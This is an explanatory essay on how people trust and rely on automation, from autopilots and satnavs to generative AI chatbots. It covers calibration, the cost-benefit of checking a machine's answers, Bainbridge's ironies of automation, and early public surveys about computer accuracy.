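# Trust in Computers, from Autopilots to Generative AI

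## What trust in a machine means, and how an autopilot differs from a chatbot

Trust in automation is a person's attitude that a machine will help them reach a goal in a situation where it could let them down. The machine may be a car's satnav, a chatbot such as ChatGPT, or an autopilot, which steers an aircraft without a pilot's hands on the controls. Psychologists and engineers have studied this attitude since the 1970s, most closely in aircraft cockpits, because people who share a task with a machine can rely on it when it is failing or refuse its help when they would benefit from it. Chatbots have since brought the problem to far more people. They are a form of generative AI, models that produce text, code or images by sampling from learned probabilities, and their errors arise differently from an autopilot's.

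### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of the early research, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. Lee and See borrow a scheme from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. In this scheme, trust is an attitude and reliance, meaning what a person does with the machine, is a behaviour. Many things can keep trust from leading to reliance. For example, a pilot may trust an autopilot and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on.

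Other researchers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the state of depending on someone. Lee and See avoid those definitions because such definitions make it hard to separate the effect of trust from that of workload or self-confidence, which also affect whether people use a machine.

Trustworthiness is a property of the machine and does not depend on how much anyone trusts it. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) makes this distinction between trust and trustworthiness and adds that both depend on the task. A programmer may have good reason to trust an assistant with a short script but not with a security check. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do.

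Some philosophers would object to the idea of trusting a machine. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) cites Karen Jones, for whom trusting someone includes optimism about that person's goodwill, which an AI system does not have. In another account in the same paper, relying on someone means predicting what they will do, while trusting them means judging what they ought to do. On either view, a person can only rely on an autopilot. According to *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025), there is broad agreement that people rely on artefacts as much as on other people, but no such agreement about trust. The dispute is partly about how to define trust. Lee and See's definition requires only an expectation of help when something is at stake, and people do have such expectations of machines.

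Trust differs from reliance: a driver may distrust her satnav because it once sent her down a farm track, yet still take every turn it gives her. Many drivers seem to follow directions they don't fully trust. In a survey of 500 Austrian car owners commissioned by the car-sales website AutoScout24 (2026), 57% said they generally follow the directions but always with some uncertainty, and only 13% said they rely on the suggested route completely. TaxiPoint's *Local Knowledge Wins* reports a survey of 1,601 British drivers by the RAC, a motoring organisation, in which 89% of satnav users said they sometimes ignore the directions. The two results are compatible, since a driver who overrules the satnav once a month still follows it on most days. Both surveys are based on drivers' own reports rather than records of the turns they took.

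Someone who doubts a satnav may still follow it because they trust their own sense of direction even less. A driver interviewed for *Driving with Guidance* (2023) said, "I do not trust my driving instincts that well, so I follow the technology".

Convenience can have the same effect. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science who doubted the accuracy of AI systems but used them heavily, because they could do so at any hour without being judged. They trusted their teaching assistants but avoided asking them questions. Pal and colleagues suggest that trust and reliance may operate independently in education. The interviews show that trust and reliance can differ, but eight are too few to show how often they do.

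*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that the complexity and uncertainty of a task change how much people rely on an AI system without changing how much they trust it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes trust as a broad impression and reliance as a series of separate decisions, which could explain this result. It also notes that reliance is hard to measure, because a person who accepts a machine's advice may already have agreed with it. For example, a driver who turns left when the satnav directs her to may have been planning to turn left anyway.

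### How an autopilot holds an altitude

An autopilot in altitude-hold mode does one narrow job. The pilot flies to the desired altitude and presses a button, and the autopilot keeps the aircraft there. Suppose the target is 10,000 feet and the measured altitude is 9,900. The autopilot subtracts the measurement from the target, which leaves a gap of 100 feet, and commands a correction proportional to the gap. In the version that FlightGear's *Controlling Altitude* sets out (FlightGear is a flight simulator), the correction is a rate of climb:

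climb rate = k × (target altitude − measured altitude)

Let k be 5 feet per minute for every foot of error. A gap of 100 feet then produces a command to climb at 500 feet per minute. At 9,950 feet the gap is 50 feet and the commanded climb is 250 feet per minute. At 10,000 feet the command is zero. If a gust lifts the aircraft to 10,040 feet, the gap becomes −40 feet and the autopilot commands a descent of 200 feet per minute. If the aircraft obeyed each command instantly, the gap would halve about every eight seconds and shrink to less than a foot within a minute. Real aircraft respond with a lag, so their controllers need more than this formula.

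The autopilot must still turn a rate of climb into a movement of the nose. Climb rate equals speed times the sine of the flight path's angle, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Aircraft Longitudinal Autopilots* (2004) builds its altitude controller from this relation. At 200 knots, a climb of 500 feet per minute needs a path about 1.4 degrees above the horizontal, and at higher speeds the angle is smaller. The autopilot in *TM 1-1510-218-10*, a military aircraft manual, makes its pitch command proportional to the altitude error and then adjusts the error signal for airspeed, presumably for this reason. Small motors called servos move the control surfaces, the sensors measure the new altitude, and the calculation repeats.

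Engineers call this a closed loop because the result of each correction becomes the next input. An open loop has no such feedback. According to a text on servomechanisms from Aircraft Spruce, an aviation supplier, the motor in an open-loop system drives the controls towards a chosen setting, but the system can't detect whether friction or wind has stopped them short.

### How a language model produces an answer

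Unlike an autopilot, which measures a gap and closes it, the language model inside a chatbot builds an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It takes the text so far, including the user's question, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It then draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

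At some point in a sentence, only three words might be possible, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The computer generates a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.6 selects the first word, one from 0.6 to 0.9 selects the second, and a higher one selects the third. Over ten runs, the second word will appear three times on average, but the chance of exactly three is about 27%, and the chance that it never appears is about 3%. These small uncertainties accumulate over a long answer. Even if the most likely word had a probability of 0.95 at each of a hundred steps, the chance of drawing it every time would be about 0.6%.

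A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as the model computed them. At 0.5, the three words above would have probabilities of roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word. Most users don't see the probabilities or the temperature setting. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, argue that a single, definitive-looking reply can lead people to assume that the model has one correct answer to each question and is highly certain of it.

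### Repeatable, right, and open about failure

A deterministic system gives the same output whenever it gets the same input in the same state. The altitude-hold loop is deterministic, and a model that samples its words is not. Determinism does not guarantee correctness, though the word easily suggests it. A deterministic system can give the same wrong output every time, with no sign of an error.

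An example from Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman shows that a chatbot can often give the same answer and still be wrong. The researchers gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, a puzzle about three unrelated women and asked which of them has an elder brother. Keira and Clarissa each have a brother, while Olive's sibling is a sister. Keira is the eldest child in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. The answer is Clarissa. Of the ten replies the researchers show, two begin by naming Clarissa and eight by naming Keira, though one of those eight contradicts itself and ends with Clarissa.

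Suppose someone had set the temperature to zero to make the model dependable. Seven of the ten replies open with "Keira", so the most likely first word was very probably "Keira", and the model would have started its answer wrong every time. Always choosing the most likely word makes a model more repeatable, but doesn't in itself make that word true. GPT-4 is old, and the puzzle doesn't show how often current models make mistakes, but the same logic applies to any model.

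Conversely, a model that gives the correct word a probability of 0.999 still draws at random, but it will be right about 999 times in a thousand. People can easily mistake consistency for accuracy. One participant in the same experiment saw ten similar answers about who invented the lightbulb and felt that the overlap made the system "pretty reliable". The overlap shows what the model tends to produce, and is only indirect evidence that the answers are correct.

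Even the setting that should remove randomness may not do so in a deployed model. Servers process many users' requests together, and changes in the grouping can alter the order in which chips add rounded numbers. This can change the result slightly, which is sometimes enough to change which of two nearly equally likely words the model picks.

Conventional software, meanwhile, can make the same mistake every time. Automotive Fleet (2006) reported that a British satnav service, Smartnav, had been sending drivers bound for the village of Crackpot onto a dirt road that ended in a 100-foot drop. Several drivers reportedly came close to the edge before the company removed the route. The FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, a training chapter from the US aviation regulator, warns pilots never to assume that the guidance on their displays is free from error. It adds that the equipment will usually perform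 "exactly as programmed"; in heading mode, for example, an autopilot will hold the selected heading until the fuel runs out.

A correctly programmed autopilot can still fly at the wrong altitude if its input is wrong. Aircraft measure altitude from the outside air pressure, which they sense through small openings called static ports. AviationPros' *Autopilot Maintenance* describes cases in which autopilots strayed from the assigned altitude after someone fitted a more secure lock to the nose compartment. The new lock stuck out about three millimetres further than the old one and disturbed the airflow over the port. If a fault like this makes the altitude read 200 feet too high, an autopilot assigned to 10,000 feet will hold the aircraft at 9,800, because it finds no difference between the measured and assigned altitudes.

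Some failures are easy to notice. In the military manual's autopilot, altitude hold disengages if the air data computer, which supplies the altitude, is not valid. But a distorted pressure reading may not trip that check, because the computer may be working properly on bad data. Slow failures are also hard to notice. In 1991, US investigators began to examine an incident aboard a transport aircraft cruising at about 31,000 feet. The crew saw failure lights for the navigation system, checked their other instruments, and discovered that the aircraft was in a steep right bank. It lost nearly 10,000 feet and approached the speed of sound before the pilots regained control, but nobody was hurt. The investigation found that a failed autopilot could roll an aircraft so gradually that its crew would barely feel the motion.

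The FAA recounts this incident in *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*, a policy statement it first proposed in 1999. Until then, it had certified autopilots on the assumption that crews would notice trouble through their training and procedures, a dedicated warning, or cues such as a change in the aircraft's attitude or engine noise. It concluded that such cues were not reliable on their own.

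A language model's output contains even fewer signs of error. The model generates false sentences by the same word-by-word sampling as true ones, and they read just as fluently. It may add that it is unsure, but it generates that remark in the same way. A standing notice that AI can make mistakes appears under every answer, so it cannot help a reader tell which answers are wrong.

### Names for the errors, and two claims to test

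Overreliance is accepting output that a person should have rejected or checked, and underreliance is rejecting output that they should have accepted. A few narrower terms describe how such errors come about:

- Automation bias: using an automated cue in place of one's own search for and weighing of information.
- Omission error: missing a problem because the automated aid did not report it, as when a crew sees no warning and fails to notice a slow roll.
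- Commission error: following a wrong automated instruction despite available evidence against it, as when a driver obeys the satnav and turns past a no-entry sign.
- Complacency: reduced monitoring of a system that has been working well.
- Fabrication: generated content that is false but presented as fact, which many people call hallucination.

Two claims about trust in computers are often taken for granted, but both need evidence. The first is that before generative AI, people trusted computers so much that they thought the machines were more accurate than themselves. The second is that people trust generative AI differently from conventional automation. Survey answers are evidence about people's trust, while records of the advice they accepted are evidence about their reliance. The uneasy drivers in Austria suggest that one kind of evidence can be a poor guide to the other.

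## Theory: when trust matches what a machine can do

In 1987 the psychologist Bonnie Muir applied theories of trust between people to people's trust in the machines they work with. She drew on the sociologist Bernard Barber, for whom trust includes an expectation that others will do their jobs competently, and on a study of couples by John Rempel and colleagues. In Rempel's account, people first trust a partner because they can predict the partner's behaviour, then because the partner seems dependable, and finally out of faith. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) cite Muir for the first stage of a similar account, in which an operator forms a mental model of the machine that is accurate enough to understand and predict its behaviour.

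Lee and See cite Muir as an early source for the idea of calibration, which is that trust should match what a machine can do. If it should, a designer who raises people's trust may make things worse. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003), a review for the European air traffic agency EUROCONTROL, plots trust against reliability and gets four combinations. People can rightly trust a reliable system, rightly distrust an unreliable one, trust an unreliable one too much, or trust a reliable one too little.

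Parasuraman and Riley, writing ten years after Muir, named the two ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. They also use a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a job without regard for the people who remain in it. Abuse tends to leave those people with whatever the machine can't do, and it can encourage both misuse and disuse.

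Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which often arise because designers overlook how rare the fault is. Suppose an alarm detects 99% of faults in a pump, goes off wrongly in 1% of the hours without a fault, and a fault occurs in one hour in a thousand. Over 100,000 hours there will be 100 faults, 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of the alarms are real. An operator who stops responding has correctly learned that most alarms are false, though ignoring them may still be a serious mistake.

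### What people base their trust on

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into three kinds, following earlier work by Lee and the engineering psychologist Neville Moray:

- Performance: what the machine does, including how reliably it has done it so far.
- Process: how the machine works, and whether its method suits the situation.
- Purpose: why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that.

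A pilot can base her trust in altitude hold on its performance, process and purpose. She has seen it work on hundreds of flights, she understands how it subtracts the plane's altitude from the target, and its manual explains what it is for. A chatbot user has weaker grounds for trust. The answers she has checked are evidence of its performance, but they may have been on other topics. Knowing that the model samples one word at a time gives her a reason for general caution, but she can't use that to identify which sentence is false. If the company offers the chatbot as an assistant for nearly everything, its purpose gives her little help in deciding which tasks to trust it with.

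People also infer one kind of information from another. A driver whose satnav has found every address may infer that its maps are complete. Another driver, who knows that the satnav's makers designed it for cars, may infer that it will send a lorry under a low bridge. Lee and See expect trust to suffer when such inferences conflict with what people observe. They also report, from research on trust between people, that trust with only one basis is fragile, while trust with several can be quite stable. This may help explain why trust in a machine survives some failures but not others.

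Trust also depends on what a person has used before. Lee and See cite a study by Riley in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did. Lee and See attribute the difference to culture, meaning a group's shared experience. The pilots may also have had better evidence, having spent years with machines that usually worked.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

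Besides poor calibration, Lee and See identify two ways trust can fail to match a machine's abilities: poor resolution and poor specificity. Resolution is how finely trust varies with the machine's capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in what the machine can do produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A pilot with high functional specificity might trust altitude hold more than automatic landing. With high temporal specificity, she would lower her trust when ice threatened the sensors and raise it again afterwards.

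Calibration alone is not enough. Suppose an aid answers 99% of questions correctly in one group, which makes up three quarters of the total, and 63% correctly in the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.75 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.63 = 0.90. Anna trusts it 90% on every question, so her trust is exactly right on average but has no resolution. Ben can tell the two groups apart, so he trusts the aid 99% on the first and 63% on the second.

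Suppose Anna and Ben each get 400 answers and have time to check 100. The aid will make about 40 errors, 3 among the 300 easy questions and 37 among the 100 hard ones. Anna has no reason to check one answer rather than another, so her 100 will contain about 10 errors, while Ben checks the hard questions, where there are about 37. If a survey asked how often the aid is right, both would answer 90%.

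Trusting people can also have high resolution. Lee and See report an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%, the opposite of what the questionnaire's name suggests. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do, but say this needs more research.

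### Advice from an aid that is sometimes wrong

*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013) uses a simple probability analysis to answer what Anna should do if she can't tell good advice from bad. The paper dates from the late 1980s, and 2013 is the year of its online copy. Marvin Cohen, the third author, later developed the notion of resolution that Lee and See adopted.

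Their imagined decision maker is right 60% of the time when working alone and has an aid that is right 70% of the time. She knows the aid is fallible, so she considers each piece of advice and accepts half of it. When she rejects it, she has less time left to solve the problem herself, and her accuracy drops to 40%. Her overall accuracy is

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.55

which is worse than either working alone or following the aid every time. The lost time isn't the whole explanation. If rejecting advice cost her nothing and she kept her 60% accuracy, she would still reach only 65%.

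The general reason is that if her decision to accept advice has nothing to do with whether it is correct, her overall accuracy is a weighted average of the aid's accuracy and her own accuracy without it. A weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the larger value, so she should always accept the advice if the aid is more accurate than she is, and always ignore it if she is more accurate. Deciding case by case helps only if she has some ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

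Lehner and colleagues then suppose she accepts 70% of the correct advice and only 30% of the wrong advice, which raises her accuracy to about 66%. They count this as an improvement, and it is better than working alone, but it's still below the 70% she would get by accepting everything. With their other numbers unchanged, she would need to accept more than about 78% of the correct advice, and reject the same share of the wrong advice, to do better than the aid alone.

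Discrimination, the user's ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice, can matter more than the quality of the aid. In another of their cases, the aid is right only 55% of the time, but the user accepts 90% of its correct advice and 10% of its wrong advice. Together they are right about 68% of the time, although neither does better than 60% alone.

Knowing one's own limits can help too. Suppose the user correctly predicts 70% of the time whether she would solve a problem herself, and follows the aid, which is right 70% of the time, whenever she expects to fail. Her accuracy is then about 74%, if the prediction takes no time and her errors are independent of the aid's. This is better than she or the aid would do alone, and she needs no insight into the aid to achieve it.

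In this analysis, Lehner and colleagues assume that every answer is simply right or wrong and that a rejected suggestion is of no use, which a real user might dispute. They admit that reading an expert system's reasoning might help a user solve the problem, but reply that a computer can supply that information without recommending an answer. They also claim that a less accurate person usually can't spot a more accurate machine's errors, which is harder to accept for present chatbots. Someone who writes worse summaries than a chatbot may still easily notice that its summary gets her name wrong.

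### When checking pays

Lehner and colleagues' example leaves out the option of taking advice and checking it. Checking takes time, so whether it is worthwhile depends on what it is likely to save.

Let e be the chance that an answer is wrong, L the loss if a wrong answer gets through, c the chance that a check catches an error, and k the cost of checking. Someone who never checks expects to lose e × L on each answer. Someone who checks pays k every time and still loses L when an error slips past, so the expected cost is k + e × (1 − c) × L. Subtract one from the other, and checking pays when

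e × c × L > k

In words, the chance of an error, times the chance of catching it, times the loss, must exceed the cost of the check.

Suppose a wrong answer wastes 100 minutes, and a check takes 5 minutes and catches 80% of errors. If the machine is right 94% of the time, a check saves an average of 0.06 × 0.8 × 100 = 4.8 minutes, so it isn't worth making. At 90% reliability, it saves an average of 8 minutes and is worth making. A check saves exactly as much time as it takes when the machine is right 93.75% of the time.

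Failing to check a machine's answers is not by itself a bias. If a machine is right 94% of the time, the effort of checking every answer may outweigh the harm from the errors. A person who then accepts every answer will accept some wrong ones, and an observer who looks only at those will see overreliance. To prove bias, a researcher has to show that the person skipped checks that were worth making given what she could have known at the time.

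Resolution reduces the time needed for checking. Anna believes that each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, so checking all 400 is worth her time. She spends 2,000 minutes and avoids 3,200 minutes of losses, a net gain of 1,200. Ben checks only the 100 hard questions. He spends 500 minutes and avoids 2,960, a net gain of 2,460. Ben lets slightly more errors through, about 10 against Anna's 8, but he saves more time overall because he doesn't spend 1,500 minutes checking answers that are nearly always right.

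By the same rule, it can be worth checking even very reliable machines when the stakes are high. If a system fails once in a million uses and a one-second glance catches 80% of its failures, the glance is worthwhile whenever a failure would be worse than losing 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks. A crash is far worse than that, so a pilot can trust the autopilot and still have good reason to glance at the altimeter.

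The result depends on whose loss a person counts. A programmer who accepts unchecked code may save herself five minutes but add a hundred minutes to a colleague's work, so her choice can be sensible for her but bad for the company. The rule also leaves out the harm done when a check leads someone to throw away a correct answer. Including that harm would make checking less worthwhile.

The value of a check depends on how well the person can recognise errors. If the catch rate falls from 80% to 20%, checking a machine that is 90% reliable saves only 2 minutes on average, less than the 5 minutes the check takes. Beginners may therefore gain the least from checking, even though they need it most.

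### What experience can teach

To apply the rule, a person needs some idea of how often the machine is wrong. The obvious way to learn this is to use the machine and see.

If a machine fails with probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A machine with a 10% error rate will get through 30 uses without an error only about 4% of the time, so its users should soon find out. For a machine that has never failed, statisticians ask how high p could be before such a clean record would become surprising. The usual standard is a chance of 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

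p ≈ 3/n

After 100 uses without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3%. After 3,000, it is about 0.1%.

No one can learn from their own use of a machine that it fails only once in a billion uses, because that would take three billion uses without a failure. A pilot who flies 20,000 hours without an autopilot failure can conclude only that the autopilot probably fails less often than about once in 7,000 hours. Regulators' target for the most catastrophic failures is roughly one in a billion hours, and showing that an autopilot meets it would take the combined records of 150,000 such pilots.

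The pilot therefore has to learn about very rare failures from other people, including the engineers who analysed the design and the investigators who collect reports from whole fleets. In Lee and See's terms, she has to rely on process and purpose, because she hasn't seen enough of the autopilot's performance to judge those failures herself. They make a similar point about engineers, whose trustworthiness people judge less by knowing a particular engineer than by the education and regulation behind the profession. If pilots trust an autopilot more than their own experience justifies, they may be trusting the system that certified it. Whether that is a mistake depends on how good the certification system is.

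The bound also assumes that people notice every error. They may not notice when an autopilot holds the wrong altitude or a chatbot invents a plausible date. If a user notices only one error in five, her bound after n apparently clean uses becomes 3/(0.2 × n), five times higher. After a hundred apparently faultless answers, the error rate could still be about 15%.

The person in the checking example, whose checks catch 80% of errors, would need about 60 checks that find no errors to bring the bound down to 6.25%, the error rate at which checking stops being worth the time. After those 300 minutes of checking, a cautious person could reasonably stop. But her results would apply only to questions like the ones she checked and to that version of the machine. An update may change the error rate, so she would have to start her record again from zero.

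### Why good automation makes a hard job for its monitor

So far, the catch rate and the time and effort a check takes have been fixed numbers. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives reasons to think that automation itself changes them. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about the operator who watches an automatic system and takes over when it fails. Her examples came mainly from chemical plants and other industrial processes, with some from the flight deck.

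Bainbridge argues that a designer may regard the operator as unreliable and want to eliminate them, but the designer's own errors can also be a major source of trouble. The designer also leaves the operator whatever tasks nobody knew how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. The general irony, she argues, is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may become.

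Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge argues that a formerly experienced operator who has spent months watching a machine do the work may now be an inexperienced one. The machine usually hands over control when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than normal.

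The operator also lacks up-to-date knowledge of what the process is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators may arrive in the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over in an emergency has no time to do this. The automated plants of her day were run by people who had once controlled them by hand, and she worried that their successors would never have the chance to learn how.

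Bainbridge thought people couldn't sustain the job of watching, even though it seems easier than taking over. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

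A deeper difficulty is that companies install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, and then ask a person to check them. The operator can't follow the calculations as they happen, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decision, Bainbridge asks, how can it be good enough to decide which of the computer's decisions to accept? She concludes that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". Her argument is strongest where the person has no independent way to check the result. It is weaker for a pilot, who can compare the autopilot's altitude with a second altimeter without calculating anything, or for a programmer, who can run a test on code that she could not have written.

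Bainbridge also saw that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by correcting for its effects, so that nobody notices the trend until the controller can no longer compensate. She therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". She mentions a study in which computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Lehner and colleagues later derived a similar result theoretically.

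Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where operators on the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present. She connects this with the value people place on their own skill. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, switching to manual looks like disuse, but it also kept the operators in practice.

She suggests that operators could control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on simulators, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. Perhaps the final irony, she writes, is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies the argument to her own profession, which tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability to remove or control. The paper argues that this variation is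 indispensable, and that few of the profession's usual remedies would work without it.

Bainbridge's argument points to a risk in following the checking rule. As a machine improves, its error rate e falls, and each check becomes less valuable. But the operator also becomes less likely to catch an error, because she is out of practice and no longer expects to find one. Skipping any single check may be sensible, but the habit may leave her unable to check well when it matters.

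### Where the attention goes

Bainbridge describes a person with one dull task, but most operators have several. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey start from this fact in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They argue that complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually studied separately, overlap and that attention plays a central part in both.

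Attention is limited, so a person doing several things at once gives less of it to a task that seems to run well on its own. Complacency should therefore appear mainly when other work competes with monitoring, and Parasuraman and Manzey find that it does. Each hour without a failure then makes it seem safe to check the machine a little less often. A failure reverses this process, but if failures are rare enough, the reversal may come too late to help.

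Looking in the right place may not be enough either. Some people who follow wrong automated advice have looked at the instrument that contradicts it without taking in what it showed. Under the checking rule, a distracted person can spend the full time on a check and get only part of its benefit. If distraction means that a 5-minute check catches 40% of errors instead of 80%, then at 90% reliability it saves 4 minutes instead of 8, and is no longer worth making.

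Parasuraman and Manzey report that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not remove complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. These findings suggest that false beliefs about machines are not the only reason people rely on them too much. An operator could know a machine's exact error rate and still miss an error while busy with another task.

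The attention account explains how people come to look at a machine less often, but not whether they are wrong to do so. Under the checking rule, it is often right to turn away from a reliable machine to a task that needs doing. An experimenter can call this a mistake only after comparing the errors people missed with what they got done in the meantime.

### Objections to calibration

Researchers studying trust have often measured reliance instead. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, observe that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are different concepts but researchers measure them in largely the same way. In a typical study, experimenters vary how trustworthy a system is and then count how often people follow its advice.

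Under the checking rule, people who trust a machine equally can behave differently. Suppose two people both believe that a machine is right 90% of the time, so that a check would save each of them 8 minutes on average. The first can check an answer in 5 minutes and does so, while the second would need 10 minutes and doesn't. A researcher who counted unchecked answers would wrongly conclude that the second person trusts the machine more. Asking people directly avoids this problem, but the results then depend on how well they can describe their own attitudes.

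Benk and Sokol also object to calibration as a goal. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because, as it correctly reports, that path is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter her from the rain, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. She followed a tool that was trustworthy about distance, so her trust was well calibrated by the usual measures, but that is little evidence of whether she decided well.

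They use a distinction from decision theory to explain the trouble. In a small-world problem, people can list the possible states of the world and the consequences of each choice, even if they don't yet know all the probabilities. In a large-world problem they can't, because some of the states, consequences or goals are unknown and perhaps unknowable. The idea of trust calibration developed in research on industrial operators, whose problems were mostly small-world. Researchers have since applied it to medicine, law enforcement and personal advice. To judge whether trust matches a system's trustworthiness, someone has to know which of its outputs are correct, and in a large-world problem often nobody does.

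Calibration also reduces the decision to accepting or rejecting a recommendation. The hiker could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone with more experience. Benk and Sokol regard following the tool as a form of delegation, one strategy alongside these others. They want AI systems to help people work out their goals and choose a strategy.

The best reply is to define calibration more exactly. Benk and Sokol themselves discuss a framework by Ziyang Guo and colleagues (2024), which bases reliance on statistical decision theory. It specifies what each outcome is worth and compares people's choices with those of an ideal decision maker who has the same information. Jessica Hullman and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing that a study without such a specification can describe what people do but can't rigorously show that they did wrong. On this view, a study has no standard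 for calling anyone overreliant unless it specifies how much effort a check takes and how much harm an error does.

Benk and Sokol answer that these frameworks work only once somebody has settled the decision problem, and so leave out the cases that matter most. This describes the frameworks' limits fairly, but the hiker is a weaker example of them than she seems. Lee and See define trust in relation to a person's goals, and her goal was presumably to get home safely. The tool could find the shortest path, but nothing in the story suggests that it could find the safest. If she trusted it with her safety, her trust did exceed what it could do, and the remedy was functional specificity, which here means trusting the tool only to find the shortest path.

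Calibration remains a usable standard for questions with a known answer, such as whether an aircraft is at 10,000 feet or whether Clarissa has an elder brother. It is harder to apply to advice that changes what a person wants. Benk and Sokol point out that an AI system may alter a user's beliefs, preferences or goals, and so shift the benchmark for judging its advice. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her job may come away with a different idea of what work is for. It isn't clear whether to judge the advice by what she wanted before the conversation or after it.

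## The historical record: how computers came to be presumed correct

In the early 1970s most people knew computers through the documents they printed. In a June 1971 survey for the Government of Canada (1972), 72% of 1,030 Canadians said they had something at home that a computer had printed, such as a bill. Few of them are likely to have operated a computer. If they trusted computers, it was because their bills usually looked right or because other people told them computers were accurate.

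It is hard to tell whether people thought computers were more accurate than themselves, because pollsters asked more about jobs, privacy and the quality of life than about errors. There is some further evidence in what buyers later expected of a computer chip and what English courts presumed about computers, though both buyers and courts had other reasons for acting as they did.

### What people told pollsters

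In 1971 *Time* magazine and the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS), which represented the computing profession, surveyed adults about computers. About 54% agreed that computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number, and 40% disagreed. Yet 75% approved of data banks that hold people's credit ratings. *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972) probably describes the same survey.

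David Ahl (1976), in *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society*, compared the AFIPS figures with a survey that his hobbyist magazine, Creative Computing, ran from February to July 1975. The magazine's survey drew 843 responses from the United States and Germany. Ahl does not say how he found the respondents, and about a third of them had training or experience in computing, so they can't represent the public of either country. He also writes that 36% were young people or students, but his table gives 36% as the share of adults.

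Two of the seventeen questions were about errors. The table gives the answers to those two and to some of the others.

| Statement | Adults: agree / disagree | Young people: agree / disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Computers make mistakes at least 10% of the time | 10% / 77% | 10% / 60% |
| Programmers and operators make mistakes, but computers are mostly error free | 67% / 19% | 72% / 13% |
| Credit data banks are a worthwhile use of computers | 64% / 13% | 64% / 8% |
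| Computers dehumanise society | 37% / 50% | 40% / 31% |
| It is possible to design systems that protect privacy | 60% / 26% | 49% / 16% |

Rejecting the first statement takes little trust in computers. Someone who believed that they get one bill in twenty wrong would reject it, though an electricity company with that error rate would send out 50,000 wrong bills in every million. The second statement combines a claim about people with a claim about machines, so a respondent might have agreed with it because they felt strongly about careless programmers. Neither statement compares computers with the respondent, so someone could call computers mostly error free and still trust their own arithmetic over their bank's.

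Under the word "FACT", Creative Computing also told its readers that the first statement was "absolutely false" and the second true. It compared the 13% who answered wrongly with people who fail tests of scientific knowledge. The survey is therefore evidence of both what computing enthusiasts taught and what their readers believed.

Among the adults surveyed, 80% said that computers were best suited to repetitive, monotonous tasks, and 73% called them a tool like a hammer or a lathe. Their trust seems to have had what Lee and See call functional specificity, covering sums and records but not every task.

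Ahl thought that people had grown more optimistic since 1971, because the share of adults who found computers dehumanising had fallen from 54% to 37%. But his respondents had a lot of computing experience, which could explain the fall even if nobody had changed their mind. Their experience does not so easily explain why support for credit data banks dropped from 75% to 64%, since it ought to have made them more favourable. Ahl suspected that some adults had already had trouble with a computerised credit record.

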